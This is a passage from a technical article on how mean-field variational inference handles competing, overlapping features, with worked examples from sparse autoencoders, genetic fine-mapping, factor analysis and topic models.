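where the 1s and 0s show which causes are present. In the linear model of activations, the left side divided by the right side equals $\exp(-\tau\,\phi_1\cdot\phi_2)$, where $\tau$ is the noise precision (one over the noise variance). The activation itself drops out. Two features whose directions overlap positively therefore compete on every token, however independently they occur in the data. Features with opposing directions support each other, as in the earlier example where $x = z_1 - z_2$ and a reading of 0 meant "both" or "neither".

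A prior could cancel the dependence if its correlations were exactly opposite to those that the likelihood creates. Hinton and colleagues call such a prior "complementary". For two overlapping features, the prior would have to make them occur together more often than chance by exactly the right amount, and there is no general reason to expect this of a network's features.

Other unknown causes can reverse the sign of the correlation between two causes. In an example from Druzdzel and Henrion, two causes compete when a third is known to be present and when it is known to be absent. But if the third has a 50% chance of being present, the effect has probability 0.99 with both of the first two causes, 0.5 with one and 0.3 with neither. Since $0.99 \times 0.3$ is more than $0.5 \times 0.5$, observing the effect now makes evidence for one cause raise the probability of the other. This can also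 happen in a dictionary. If a third feature points along the sum of the first two, an activation equal to that sum could mean that the third is on alone or that the first two are on together, so evidence for the first is also evidence for the second. The overlap between two features therefore doesn't determine how they are correlated in a posterior over thousands of features.

### Two features that nearly coincide

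The simplest case of competition has two features. This example uses the model of Vafaii and colleagues, with on/off latent variables, a factorised prior and normal noise. The feature directions $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ have unit length and a cosine of 0.95, each feature is on with prior probability 0.1, and the noise precision is 20. The activation is halfway between the two directions, at $x = (\phi_1+\phi_2)/2$.

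There are only four settings, so the exact posterior is easy to compute. Each setting's posterior probability is proportional to its prior times $\exp(-10d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between $x$ and that setting's reconstruction.

| Features on | Prior | $d^2$ | Exact posterior | One mean-field solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.81 | 0.975 | 0.0003 | 0.0007 |
| Only the first | 0.09 | 0.025 | 0.4998 | 0.9993 |
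| Only the second | 0.09 | 0.025 | 0.4998 | less than 0.00000001 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0.975 | 0.000004 | 0.000008 |

For the mean-field solution, collect the terms of the log joint that depend on the latent variables. Because $z_i^2 = z_i$ for an on/off variable, they are

$$7.30\,z_1 + 7.30\,z_2 - 19\,z_1z_2.$$

The 7.30 combines the prior log odds, $\ln(0.1/0.9) = -2.20$, with $20 \times 0.975 - 10$ from the likelihood. The 19 is the precision times the cosine. Averaging over the other variable replaces it with its probability, so the updates are

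$$\operatorname{logit} r_1 = 7.30 - 19\,r_2, \qquad \operatorname{logit} r_2 = 7.30 - 19\,r_1,$$

where $\operatorname{logit} r = \ln\frac{r}{1-r}$.

If $r_2$ starts at 0, the first update gives $r_1 \approx 0.9993$. The second gives $\operatorname{logit} r_2 \approx -11.7$, so $r_2 \approx 0.00001$, and further updates change almost nothing. Starting with $r_1 = 0$ and updating $r_2$ first gives the same result with the two values swapped. The algorithm does perform a kind of explaining away, since the term $-19r_2$ lets one feature suppress the other, but it loses the uncertainty about which feature is on.

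The KL divergence of either solution from the posterior is only about 0.69, or $\ln 2$. As the table shows, the approximation is almost exactly the posterior with "only the second" deleted and every other probability doubled, so $\ln(q/p)$ is about $\ln 2$ wherever $q$ puts any weight. Sheng and colleagues show more generally that when the peaks are completely separated and the approximation keeps only an explanation with posterior weight $w$, deleting the others adds $-\ln w$ to the divergence. With 100 equally probable explanations, this adds only 4.6, although the approximation would give near certainty to an explanation whose true probability is 0.01.

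### Why the even-handed solution is unstable

The two updates also have a symmetric solution, $r_1 = r_2 \approx 0.405$, whose divergence from the posterior is about 3.85. Because this solution treats the features as independent, it gives 35% probability to "neither" and 16% to "both", although each has almost no probability under the posterior.

The algorithm would stay at this solution only if it started exactly there. The slope of the update is $-19r(1-r)$, which is about $-4.6$ near the solution, so a small change in $r_2$ produces a change in $r_1$ about 4.6 times as large and in the opposite direction. The next update multiplies the change by about $-4.6$ again, so a full cycle enlarges it about 21 times. If $r_2$ starts at 0.40, its values after each cycle are 0.31, 0.0004 and then about 0.00001, and the algorithm settles on the first feature. If it starts at 0.41, the values are 0.52,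 0.997 and then about 0.999, and the algorithm settles on the second.

Minimizing the divergence with another method would not help, because the symmetric solution is a saddle point. Raising one probability while lowering the other reduces the divergence.

The starting point can outweigh evidence that favours one feature. If the activation is exactly $\phi_2$, the true posterior gives about 0.73 to the second feature and 0.27 to the first. But if both probabilities start at zero and the algorithm updates $r_1$ first, it settles on the first feature with probability 0.999. This solution is a local optimum. The mirror-image solution has a higher ELBO, so a second run from a different start would reveal the mistake. At the midpoint the two ELBOs are equal, so comparing them doesn't help.

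### How much overlap does it take?

Turner, Berkes and Sahani, in *Technical Report for Biases in Variational Learning*, analyse a pair of on/off variables that are each on half the time and differ with probability $\Delta$. The mean-field probability satisfies

$$\operatorname{logit} r = (2r-1)\ln\frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta}.$$

One solution is always $r = 1/2$, which is correct for each variable. It is the only solution until $\Delta$ falls below about 0.12, which corresponds to a correlation above about 0.76. Beyond that point, the $r = 1/2$ solution becomes unstable and the approximation settles near "both on" or "both off". Two normal variables with correlation 0.75 lose 56% of their variance under mean-field, while these on/off variables lose none at the same correlation. At a correlation of 0.98, the on/off approximation gives a probability of 0.99 or 0.01 when the true probability is 0.5.

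The two-feature example behaves much the same way, but without equal prior odds the probabilities are slightly wrong even before the split. In the following results, only the cosine varies, and the activation is always at the midpoint.

| Cosine | Exact probability of each feature | Mean-field probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.18 and 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.24 and 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.62 and 0.05 |
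| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.94 and 0.001 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.999 and 0.00001 |

The change comes at a cosine of about 0.26, but ambiguous activations are rarer at low overlap. At a cosine of 0.95, the midpoint is only 0.7 noise standard deviations from either feature direction, so ambiguous activations are common. At 0.3, it is 2.6 standard deviations away. Lower noise strengthens the coupling, so less overlap is enough to cause a split, but it also makes ambiguous activations rarer.

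The problem also arises only when rival explanations differ in at least two latent variables. If the only doubt is whether one feature is on, a product distribution can represent that doubt with $r = 0.5$. Sheng and colleagues define separation to require that the peaks lie apart along two coordinates. They also show that the explanation with more posterior weight isn't always selected, because a product distribution may fit the other peak better. If the best fit within one peak has a divergence 1 larger than the best fit within the other, that peak needs about 73% of the posterior weight to be selected.

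A richer family of approximations would remove the restriction that causes the problem here, but the optimisation might still lose a peak. *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (2024) studies approximations that are mixtures of normal distributions. Even when the family contained the exact answer, the optimisation could lose a peak because the components' means aligned or some of their weights vanished.

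### Correlated predictors in genetics

Statisticians encountered this failure in regression before anyone applied sparse autoencoders to language models. A geneticist may be trying to find which of many DNA variants affect a trait, but neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so several can predict the trait about equally well. Carbonetto and Stephens (2012), in *Scalable Variational Inference for Bayesian Variable Selection in Regression*, tested mean-field inference on this problem. In their model, each variant has an on/off variable for whether it belongs in the regression, and a normally distributed effect if it does. The variants correspond to feature directions, and the correlations between variants correspond to the cosines between those directions.

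The first experiment used two predictors and 1,000 observations, and only the first predictor affected the outcome. When the correlation between the predictors was 0.2, the mean-field inclusion probabilities were close to the exact ones. At 0.8, the exact probabilities were 0.61 and 0.42, but mean-field gave 0.75 and 0.19. At 0.99, the exact probabilities were 0.62 and 0.60, and there were two mean-field solutions, each giving one predictor a probability near 1 and the other about 0.17. Both solutions still approximated the distribution of the number of included predictors accurately, with a largest error of 0.06.

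A larger test used real genotypes from 2,000 people at 1,037 variants around the gene IL27. Carbonetto and Stephens simulated a trait that depended on 20 randomly chosen variants, and repeated this 50 times. They compared mean-field with long Markov chain Monte Carlo runs. In one case the sampler gave a variant a probability of 0.89, while mean-field gave 1.00 to a neighbour whose correlation with it was 0.95. In a nearby block of highly correlated variants, the sampler spread its probability over many variants and mean-field did not. The expected number of included variants in that block was still similar, at 1.19 from the sampler and 1.08 from mean-field.

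Estimates of the noise variance and of the share of variants that mattered were about as accurate as in an earlier simulation with independent variants. The second estimate depends on how many variants are included, and it makes little difference which ones they are. (Carbonetto and Stephens caution that the larger sample, 2,000 people against 500 in the earlier simulation, may explain some of this accuracy.)

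The same reasoning applies to the two-feature example. The expected number of active features is 0.9997 under the exact posterior and 0.9993 under mean-field. We can therefore rely on the approximation to conclude that one of the two features is on, but concluding that it is the first feature is no better than a coin toss.

Sums over a group are less reliable when the rival explanations contain different numbers of causes, such as one feature versus a pair, because selecting one explanation then also gets the count wrong. Carbonetto and Stephens's last test, on Crohn's disease, suggests that this caution matters in practice. They analysed about 442,000 variants in 4,686 people and added up the inclusion probabilities within short segments of the genome. Eleven regions had a sum above 0.9 according to at least one of the two methods.

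Carbonetto and Stephens conclude that the regions mostly coincide, but the agreement looks weaker in the individual numbers. The sum was above 0.9 under both methods in only six of the eleven regions. In two of those six, mean-field found about half as many variants as the sampler (1.3 against 2.6, and 1.0 against 2.1). In two of the other five regions, on chromosomes 9 and 14, the sampler's sum was above 0.9 and the mean-field sum was below 0.1.

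The sampler may be wrong in some of these cases, since it may not have converged with so many variants. Larger studies had not found the regions on chromosomes 9 and 14, but they had confirmed a region on chromosome 18 where mean-field gave the higher sum. They had also confirmed two regions outside the eleven where the sampler gave the higher sum. The real data therefore support group sums as a better summary than individual probabilities, but do not show that group sums are always accurate.

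### One token or a whole dataset

An analyst reading a single feature on a single token needs the probability that the feature is on, and mode selection distorts that probability. In the two-feature example, if the features are equally common, then across tokens where exactly one is on, the difference between the two log posterior probabilities has a mean of 1 in favour of the true feature and a standard deviation of 1.4. Even if mean-field always finds the better of its two solutions, it picks the right feature on only about 76% of these tokens, yet its confidence is about 99.9% each time.

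Averages over a dataset can be much more accurate than estimates for single tokens. If the model is right, exact posterior probabilities averaged over enough tokens equal the true frequency of each feature. Mean-field averages aren't guaranteed to do so, but in this symmetric case the errors cancel and each feature is correctly assigned half of the tokens.

The cancellation fails when one feature is more common than the other. Suppose the first feature accounts for 90% of these tokens and the second for 10%, and the prior reflects this. On most tokens where the second feature is actually on, the first is still the more probable explanation, and mean-field attributes those tokens entirely to it. The second feature's average falls from 10% to about 3%. More tokens would not correct this figure, because the errors are all in the same direction. Sheng and colleagues connect this loss of the minority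 explanation with bias amplification in machine learning.

A fixed starting point can cause worse errors. If the algorithm starts both probabilities at zero and always updates the first feature first, it chooses the first feature even when the activation is exactly $\phi_2$. Over a dataset, the second feature would then seem almost never to occur. The combined frequency of the two features would still be about right, as would any other average that treats them as interchangeable.

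These errors can also affect the dictionary if training uses the same inferences to adjust the feature directions. Turner and colleagues expected the learned directions to be severely biased when inference factorises over causes, because estimating them correctly requires handling explaining away properly.

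## What changes when the number and meaning of the latent variables are unknown?

An analyst who trains a dictionary has to learn what the latent variables are and infer their values. Psychologists often avoid the first task by using a confirmatory factor model. Before seeing the data, they decide how many factors there are and which measurements each factor affects. For example, they might assume, based on theory, that an arithmetic test depends on mathematical ability but not verbal ability. They then use the data to estimate only the loadings (the sizes of the effects), the variances and correlations, and each person's scores on the factors.

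### Two factors with separate measurements

Once the loadings are known, this is the linear model of activations with a correlated prior. Let $S$ be the covariance matrix of the factors, $L$ the matrix of loadings and $N$ the diagonal matrix of noise variances. The posterior precision of one person's factor scores is

$$\Lambda = S^{-1} + L^\top N^{-1} L.$$

For any two factors, the off-diagonal entry of the second term is a sum over measurements. Each measurement contributes the product of its loadings on the two factors, divided by its noise variance. If every measurement loads on only one factor, all these products are zero and the second term is diagonal. Any coupling between the scores then comes from the prior.

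In this example, two factors have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and each has five measurements with variance 1 and loading 0.7. Each measurement's noise variance is $1 - 0.49 = 0.51$, so each factor's measurements add $5 \times 0.49/0.51 = 4.80$ to its precision. The table compares these factors with two dictionary directions that have a cosine of 0.95, unit prior variance and a noise precision of 20.

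| | Two factors | Two overlapping directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagonal of the precision matrix | 6.14 | 21 |
| Off-diagonal entry | −0.67 | 19 |
| Posterior correlation | 0.11 | −0.90 |
| True variance | 0.165 | 0.263 |
| Mean-field variance | 0.163 | 0.048 |
| Variance lost | 1% | 82% |

More data have opposite effects in the two cases. With 20 measurements per factor instead of five, the diagonal entries grow to 20.5 while the off-diagonal entry stays at −0.67, and the loss falls to 0.1%. Reducing the noise around the overlapping directions increases the diagonal and off-diagonal entries together, and the loss rises towards 90%.

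The protection comes from the zeros in the loadings, and it weakens considerably when those loadings are modestly different from zero. If each of the ten measurements also has a loading of 0.3 on the other factor, with its total variance still 1, the posterior correlation becomes −0.62 and mean-field underestimates the posterior variance by 38%.

### Loadings are harder than scores

In practice the loadings are unknown too, and a mean-field approximation usually treats them as independent of the factor scores. Dang and Maestrini (2021), in *Fitting Structural Equation Models via Variational Approximations*, tested such an approximation on a model with one factor, visual ability, and three tests that 301 pupils had taken. They gave every pupil's factor score, every loading and every variance its own independent distribution, and set the first loading to 1 to fix the factor's scale. The estimated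 posterior means were close to those from Markov chain Monte Carlo, but the posterior variances were too small for every parameter.

They then simulated 1,000 datasets from the fitted model and counted how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true value:

| | Mean-field | Mean-field with bootstrap | Markov chain Monte Carlo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second loading | 78% | 96% | 96% |
| Third loading | 54% | 91% | 94% |
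| Factor variance | 55% | 94% | 95% |

The bootstrap refits the model to resampled data and uses the spread of the estimates to measure uncertainty. It works here because the estimates themselves are good. Refitting many times is also practical, since one mean-field fit took about 0.05 seconds, compared with about four minutes for one Monte Carlo run.

The intervals are too narrow because mean-field again gives each loading essentially the variance it would have if the pupils' scores were known. But uncertainty about the scores makes the loadings more uncertain too. A larger factor variance with smaller loadings on the second and third tests would explain those two tests equally well, and only the first test can rule this out.

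*Statistical Inference in Mean-Field Variational Bayes* covers models with a fixed number of parameters and independent observations. It shows that, with plenty of data, the mean-field estimate matches the maximum-likelihood estimate, the parameter value that makes the data most probable. The mean-field variance is too small, though, because it is calculated as if the latent variables had been observed. In a one-parameter model, if observing the latent variables would double the information about the parameter, the mean-field variance is half what it should be.

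For models with several factors, Dang and Maestrini kept each person's scores in one joint distribution, which preserves the correlations between the scores. They fitted four correlated factors to a self-concept questionnaire completed by 265 adolescents. The estimates of the loadings and factor covariances showed no substantial bias, and the bootstrapped intervals were close to the Monte Carlo ones. They did not compare the plain mean-field intervals for this model, so the result supports the covariance estimates but not their mean-field intervals.

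Mean-field variances can be unreliable even when the structure is known. In *Partially factorized variational inference for high-dimensional mixed models*, Goplerud, Papaspiliopoulos and Zanella (2023) study regressions in which groups such as states have their own effects, and the analyst knows which effect applies to each observation. The three researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, the fully factorised approximation increasingly understates uncertainty as the numbers of observations and parameters grow.

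For example, suppose a survey covers 50 states with 20 respondents each, and an answer is the sum of a national average, a state effect with variance 1 and noise with variance 1. Raising the national average and lowering every state effect by the same amount leaves all the predictions unchanged. The true posterior variance of the national average is $1/50 + 1/1000 = 0.021$. An approximation that treats the national average as independent of the state effects gives $1/1000$, which is 21 times too small. With 200 respondents per state, it is 201 times too small. Goplerud and colleagues avoid this underestimate by keeping selected groups of effects dependent on the rest, which takes little extra computation.

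### Learning directions with a factorised posterior

In the cases so far, the mean-field approximation has distorted the uncertainty but not the estimates. It also distorts the estimates when it treats latent variables from the same observation, such as two features on one token, as independent.

Variational expectation maximisation (variational EM) alternates between inferring the latent variables and adjusting the parameters $\theta$, such as the dictionary. Both steps raise the ELBO, which is lower than the log-likelihood $\log p(x \mid \theta)$ by the mean-field divergence. If that divergence varies with $\theta$, the parameters that maximise the ELBO can differ from those that maximise the likelihood. *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time-series models* (Turner, Berkes and Sahani, 2008; book chapter by Turner and Sahani, 2011) concludes that a good approximation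 for learning needs a divergence that changes little with the parameters, not necessarily a small one.

In their technical report, Turner and colleagues set up a two-factor model in which the size of this bias can be worked out by hand. Two independent standard normal strengths multiply two directions of unit length in a plane, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. Let $c_0$ be the true cosine between the directions, $c$ the cosine in the model being fitted, and $a = 1 + \sigma^2$. With unlimited data, the log-likelihood per activation is, up to a constant,

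$$-\tfrac12\left[\log(a^2 - c^2) + \frac{a + c_0}{a + c} + \frac{a - c_0}{a - c}\right],$$

which is highest at $c = c_0$. The mean-field divergence is $-\tfrac12\log(1 - c^2/a^2)$. Subtracting it cancels the logarithm that contains $c$, leaving only the two fractions. The ELBO is therefore highest where

$$\frac{a + c}{a - c} = \sqrt{\frac{a + c_0}{a - c_0}}.$$

With a noise variance of 0.05, a true cosine of 0.95 gives a learned cosine of 0.67, so directions that are 18 degrees apart are learned as 48 degrees apart. A true cosine of 0.5 becomes 0.27, 0.1 becomes 0.05, and only perpendicular directions keep their true cosine.

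The bias also makes the error that caused it look smaller. At the true cosine, mean-field underestimates the posterior variance of each strength by 82%. An analyst who assumed the learned directions were correct and computed the exact posterior for them would find an underestimate of only 40%. Comparing the learned model with the data gives a better warning, because the model predicts a variance of 0.38 along the difference between the two directions, while the variance in the data is 0.10.

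The same calculation for the two confirmatory factors gives a much smaller bias. If the analyst knows everything except the correlation between the factors, and uses a factorised posterior for each person's scores, a true correlation of 0.50 is estimated as 0.47.

More data would not remove either bias, because every new activation or person adds its own divergence to the total. *Statistical Inference in Mean-Field Variational Bayes* avoids this problem by keeping each observation's latent variables in one block. Its approximation separates the parameters from the latent variables, which affects the estimates less as the parameters become better known.

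A richer approximation can make the bias worse. Turner and colleagues' 2008 example has two hidden signals over two time steps, and the observer sees their sum plus noise at each step. An approximation that treated the signals as independent overestimated the noise variance, and one that treated the time steps as independent underestimated it. Full mean-field did both and had the largest divergence from the true posterior, but the two biases partly cancelled, so its estimate of the noise variance could be the best of the three. All three underestimated how strongly each signal persisted from one step to the next. Using only the most probable setting of the latent variables was worse than any of them, because it drove the estimated noise variance to zero.

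The direction of the bias thus depends on the parameter and on which dependencies the approximation removes. In *Understanding Local Linearisation in Variational Gaussian Process State Space Models*, Cheema proves a related result for time-series models that also learn the rule by which hidden states change. Treating the rule and the hidden states as independent excessively biases the estimate of the process noise, the random part of the change from one state to the next.

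### One feature or two?

Researchers often choose the number of latent variables by comparing ELBOs because they cannot compute the evidence itself. This can fail in the same two-direction model. In one example, the true cosine is 0.95 and the noise variance is known to be 0.05. One candidate model has the two true directions, and the other has a single direction halfway between them, with a strength whose variance is 1.95.

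The two-direction model has the higher log-likelihood, by 0.15 per activation or about 153 over a thousand activations, which is overwhelming evidence for two features. But its mean-field divergence is 0.85 per activation, while the single-direction model's is zero because it has only one latent variable and so no correlations to ignore. The ELBO is therefore higher for the single direction by 0.70 per activation. Relearning the directions, with their lengths still fixed at 1, reduces this difference to 0.41 but does not reverse it.

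An analyst comparing ELBOs would conclude that there was one feature, and would become more confident as the data accumulated. In topic models, however, mean-field can find differences between topics that the data cannot reveal, so it doesn't always find too few latent variables.

### Topics that the data cannot reveal

A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics, such as 70% sport and 30% politics. The usual topic model for text is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), in which each word comes from one of the document's topics. *An Instability in Variational Inference for Topic Models* (Ghorbani, Javadi and Montanari, 2018) analysed a simplified version in which a document is a vector, the weighted sum of topic vectors plus normal noise. This version has the same form as a dictionary model, with topics in place of feature directions and weights in place of strengths.

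The data came from the model itself, and the algorithm had the correct priors. The topics were real, but when the signal was weak enough, no method could recover them better than chance. The correct posterior is then symmetric between topics, and its mean gives every topic equal weight in every document. Mean-field inference instead assigned the documents different mixtures of distinct topics, uncorrelated with the true ones.

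They explain the mechanism with a simpler problem. Each of $n$ people has a hidden sign, $+1$ or $-1$, and the data are noisy comparisons between every pair, with signal strength $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is below 1, nobody can recover the signs better than chance in a large population, so the right answer for each person is an expected sign of 0. The mean-field update for the vector $m$ of expected signs is

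$$m_i = \tanh\Big(\lambda \sum_{j \neq i} X_{ij} m_j\Big),$$

where $X_{ij}$ is the comparison between persons $i$ and $j$. Near zero, this is almost the same as multiplying $m$ by the matrix $\lambda X$. In a large population, a matrix of pure noise on this scale has a largest eigenvalue of about 2, so one pattern of signs grows by a factor of about $2\lambda$ at each update. When $\lambda$ is above 0.5, the factor is above 1 and the algorithm moves away from zero. For $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 1, it settles on signs that come from the noise and gives them probabilities above one half.

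In the topic model, with two topics, 5,000 documents and 5,000 dimensions, mean-field became unstable at a signal strength of about 2.2 (on a different scale from $\lambda$), but recovery became possible only at 6. Ghorbani and colleagues checked nominal 90% intervals for the documents' topic weights in one simulation at each of three strengths. The intervals contained the true weight 87% of the time at strength 2, 65% at 4.1 and 51% at 6.

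This error is more serious than an interval that is too narrow, because the centre is also wrong. Mean-field inference gives the exact mean when the posterior is normal, but this model multiplies two sets of unknowns, the weights and the topics, and its posterior is not normal. A different optimiser wouldn't help, because the instability comes from the mean-field objective. The Thouless–Anderson–Palmer (TAP) free energy, a correction from the physics of disordered magnets, removes this instability by accounting for each variable's influence on itself through the others.

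The result shows that distinct latent variables and confident assignments don't establish that an algorithm has found real structure, even when the model is correct. This is a warning for dictionary learning, but it doesn't show that any published feature is spurious. The simulated noise had no structure and the signal was deliberately weak, whereas a trained network's activations contain strong regularities.

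### When there is enough data for each latent variable

Mean-field has a much better guarantee when the topics are known and each document has many words. Zhong, Mukherjee and Sen (2025), in *Variational Inference for Latent Variable Models in High Dimensions*, study LDA with known topics, where the latent variables are each document's topic proportions and the topic behind each word. For $D$ documents, $K$ topics and $n$ words in total, they prove that the divergence per word is at most a constant times

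$$\frac{DK}{n}\log\Big(\frac{n}{DK} + 1\Big).$$

This bound goes to zero when $n$ is much larger than $DK$, or equivalently when the average document has many more words than there are topics. It holds even if the documents did not come from the model. It also has the right form, because in at least one case the divergence is at least a fixed fraction of it.

A small divergence per word still permits large errors about a document, just as the variances in the earlier example were ten times too small despite a small entropy gap per variable. In the case that Zhong and colleagues use for their lower bound, the topics all have the same word probabilities, so the words contain no information about the topic proportions. With two topics and their choice of prior, the true posterior variance of a document's share of the first topic is 0.125, the same as in the prior. For a 500-word document, the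 mean-field variance is about 0.0005, because the approximation treats the 500 uncertain topic assignments as if they were observed. This is 250 times too small, although the divergence is only about 0.007 per word.

The theorem therefore justifies using mean-field for the log evidence per word and for averages over many words, but not for the intervals for a single document's topics.

In their 2018 analysis, Ghorbani and colleagues studied a harder setting because the topics were unknown. Zhong and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that the amount of data must then also be large compared with the number of topics times the vocabulary size. This condition failed in the 2018 analysis because the dimension of each topic grew in proportion to the number of documents. Features in superposition also resemble the difficult case, though only by analogy, because a token's activation is like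 a document with fewer words than topics. Sparsity may make up for some of that shortage, but the LDA theorem does not cover this effect.

More data doesn't help if the approximation treats two variables as independent when a single observation makes them dependent. Zhong and colleagues prove this for the mixed-membership network model, in which people belong to several groups and take on one group's role in each interaction. Suppose there are two groups, links are more likely between roles from different groups, and every possible link is present. Each link is then evidence that the two people had different roles, but not of who had which, a dependence similar to the competition between two overlapping features. A fully factorised approximation cannot represent this dependence, and its divergence per pair of people stays above a fixed positive number however large the network grows.

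Treating the two roles in an interaction as one variable with $K^2$ possible values is enough to make the divergence per pair go to zero, as long as the number of people is much larger than the number of groups. For a dictionary, the equivalent would be to keep strongly overlapping features in one block. This is harder because the analyst has to learn which features overlap, whereas the network model specifies which roles belong together.

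### A preference for perpendicular axes

In the two-direction model, both directions had a fixed length of 1. If the lengths are free, the mean-field bias takes a different form. The data have variance 2.0 along the sum of the true directions and 0.1 along their difference. A model with one direction of length 1.40 along the sum and another of length 0.22 along the difference produces exactly the same distribution of activations as the true model.

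Many pairs of directions give the same likelihood, because rotating a set of independent standard normal variables gives another such set. But the ELBO is highest for the perpendicular pair, because the mean-field approximation is exact when the directions are perpendicular.

The analyst would then have the right number of latent variables, a perfect fit and correct uncertainties, but the variables would represent the wrong quantities. If the true features represented "French" and "Belgium", the learned ones would represent their sum and their difference, and no check of the posterior variances would reveal this.

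The perpendicular directions in this example are the principal components of the data, which are the direction of greatest variance and the direction of greatest remaining variance perpendicular to it. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) found a similar effect in nonlinear models. A variational autoencoder consists of two neural networks trained together to raise the ELBO. An encoder maps each input to a mean and a variance for every latent variable, and a decoder reconstructs the input from random draws of those variables. The encoder usually gives no correlations between the latent variables, so its posterior is factorised.

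Researchers had noticed that these models often learned interpretable latent variables, such as one for an object's size and another for its position, although nothing in the design explicitly required it. Rolínek and colleagues attribute this to the factorised posterior and the random draws, which together push the decoder towards local orthogonality, meaning that small changes in different latent variables move the output in perpendicular directions.

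Mean-field inference favors perpendicular axes, which is useful when the true factors have perpendicular effects but wrong when features overlap. Even with perpendicular effects, the axes can remain undetermined, because if two perpendicular directions have the same length, rotating them together in their plane gives another perpendicular pair with the same ELBO.

In 2019 Locatello and colleagues proved that unsupervised learning cannot recover the true factors without further assumptions about the models and the data. The rotation argument extends to nonlinear decoders. We can convert any set of independent continuous latent variables to standard normal variables by matching percentiles, rotate them, and convert them back. The new variables are independent and have the same distributions as the originals, but each generally mixes several of the originals. A decoder that first undoes these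 steps produces exactly the same data. Even unlimited data could not distinguish the two models, so the factors are not identifiable.

Not knowing the number and meaning of the latent variables is a separate problem from the mean-field error, since exact inference would face it too. A factorised posterior makes some solutions more likely than others, but this is not evidence that the chosen solution is correct.

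Later work has concentrated on assumptions that restore identifiability. Khemakhem and colleagues showed in 2020 that an additional observed variable, such as a class label or a time, can be enough if the distributions of the latent variables change with it in sufficiently varied ways. Another approach restricts the decoder. If the decoder is linear and the latent variables are independent but not normally distributed, rotating them usually makes them dependent, so the data can reveal the true directions up to order and scale. Sparse autoencoders also use a linear decoder and strongly non-normal latent variables, but the classical result requires at least as many measurements as latent variables, and this condition does not hold under superposition.

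## Where do sparse autoencoders assume that features are independent?

A standard sparse autoencoder contains no mean-field approximation, because it never computes a posterior. Training one does assume independence, but in the prior.

### The training loss as a probability model

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, derive this prior from the training loss, following work on sparse coding by Olshausen and Field in the 1990s. Hold the dictionary fixed, with directions of unit length, and take the linear model of activations with noise variance $\sigma^2$. Because the noise is normal,

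$$\log p(x \mid z) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big\|x - \sum_i z_i\phi_i\Big\|^2 + \text{constant}.$$

For the prior, give each strength its own exponential distribution, $p(z_i) = \nu e^{-\nu z_i}$ for $z_i \ge 0$, with mean $1/\nu$. The strengths are independent, so the joint prior is a product and its logarithm is the sum $-\nu\sum_i z_i$. Adding the two logarithms and multiplying by $-2\sigma^2$ gives

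$$\Big\|x - \sum_i z_i\phi_i\Big\|^2 + 2\sigma^2\nu\sum_i z_i + \text{constant},$$

which is the SAE loss with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\nu$. The strengths that minimise it are the most probable ones given the activation, known as the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate. The reconstruction error comes from the noise model and the penalty from the prior. Because the penalty is a sum over features, the prior is a product over features.

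When the directions are perpendicular, the loss splits into one term per feature and is minimized by $z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\phi_i\cdot x - \lambda/2)$, which is the standard encoder with $a_i = \phi_i$ and $b_i = -\lambda/2$. When directions overlap, the encoder only approximates the MAP estimate.

Interpreting the penalty as a prior has limits. A draw from an exponential distribution is almost never exactly zero, so under this prior every feature would be active on every token, whereas Templeton and colleagues found fewer than 300 active out of millions. The zeros in an SAE's output come from reporting the most probable setting rather than from the prior. A penalty can also be useful without representing anyone's belief about the data, so showing that activations violate the prior is not enough to show that an SAE finds the wrong features.

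### A point estimate has no width

A MAP estimate has no variance to understate. It also accounts for competition between features, because the minimization is over all the strengths jointly. For example, suppose the earlier pair of directions has a cosine of 0.95, the noise variance is 0.05, and each strength has a prior mean of 1, so that $\lambda = 0.1$. If the activation is exactly $\phi_1$, the MAP estimate is 0.95 for the first feature and 0 for the second. Estimating each feature separately along its own direction would give 0.95 and 0.90.

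The MAP estimate doesn't show how many other settings fit almost as well. If the activation is halfway between the two directions, the estimate is 0.47 for both features. Under the exact posterior, the strengths add up to about 1, but how that total is split between the features is nearly arbitrary. There is about a 64% chance that one feature is at least twice as strong as the other. An analyst who treated the MAP estimate as certain would be more overconfident than one using mean-field inference, but that error would come from how the analyst interpreted the number.

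### Four separate assumptions

A JumpReLU SAE gives each feature a learned threshold and penalizes the number of active features. This penalty is also a sum over features, so the prior is again a product. A TopK SAE keeps exactly $K$ features, which Lubana and colleagues interpret as a prior that makes every set of $K$ features equally likely. That prior is not quite a product. With 16 active features out of 3,072, the correlation between any two is only about $-0.0003$, but the number of active features is always 16, whereas it would have a standard deviation of about 4 if the features were independent.

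The following table separates this kind of independence from three other assumptions. It includes variational SAEs, whose encoders return a distribution for each strength.

| Assumption | What it loses | Methods that make it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features are independent in the prior | Knowledge of which features tend to occur together | ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, TopK SAEs (nearly), the model of Vafaii and colleagues |
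| Tokens or image patches are independent in the prior | Evidence from neighbouring tokens or patches | All of these |
| The posterior is factorised | Dependence between features that could explain the same activation, and usually some of the uncertainty about each | Variational SAEs, the model of Vafaii and colleagues |
| One encoder pass gives a point estimate | All the uncertainty, and sometimes the most probable setting too | ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs |

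Only the factorised posterior is a mean-field approximation. The encoder in the last row does not return a posterior, and it would still be limited if it returned probabilities. Vafaii and colleagues prove that, in their on/off model, no function of a single projection of the activation can equal the exact posterior probability of a feature whose direction partly overlaps another's.

A wrong prior over features matters most when the activation is ambiguous. Suppose two features are each active on 10% of tokens, and both are active on 9%. If the first is active, the second has a 90% chance of being active too, but a prior that treats them as independent still gives it 10%. Under that prior, the evidence from the activation must be 81 times stronger, as a likelihood ratio, to reach the same conclusion.

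### Independence between tokens has a different effect

In the usual model, each token's activation depends only on that token's feature strengths. If the prior is also independent across tokens, the exact posterior factorises across tokens, so any error from treating tokens as independent would come from the model and not from the mean-field approximation.

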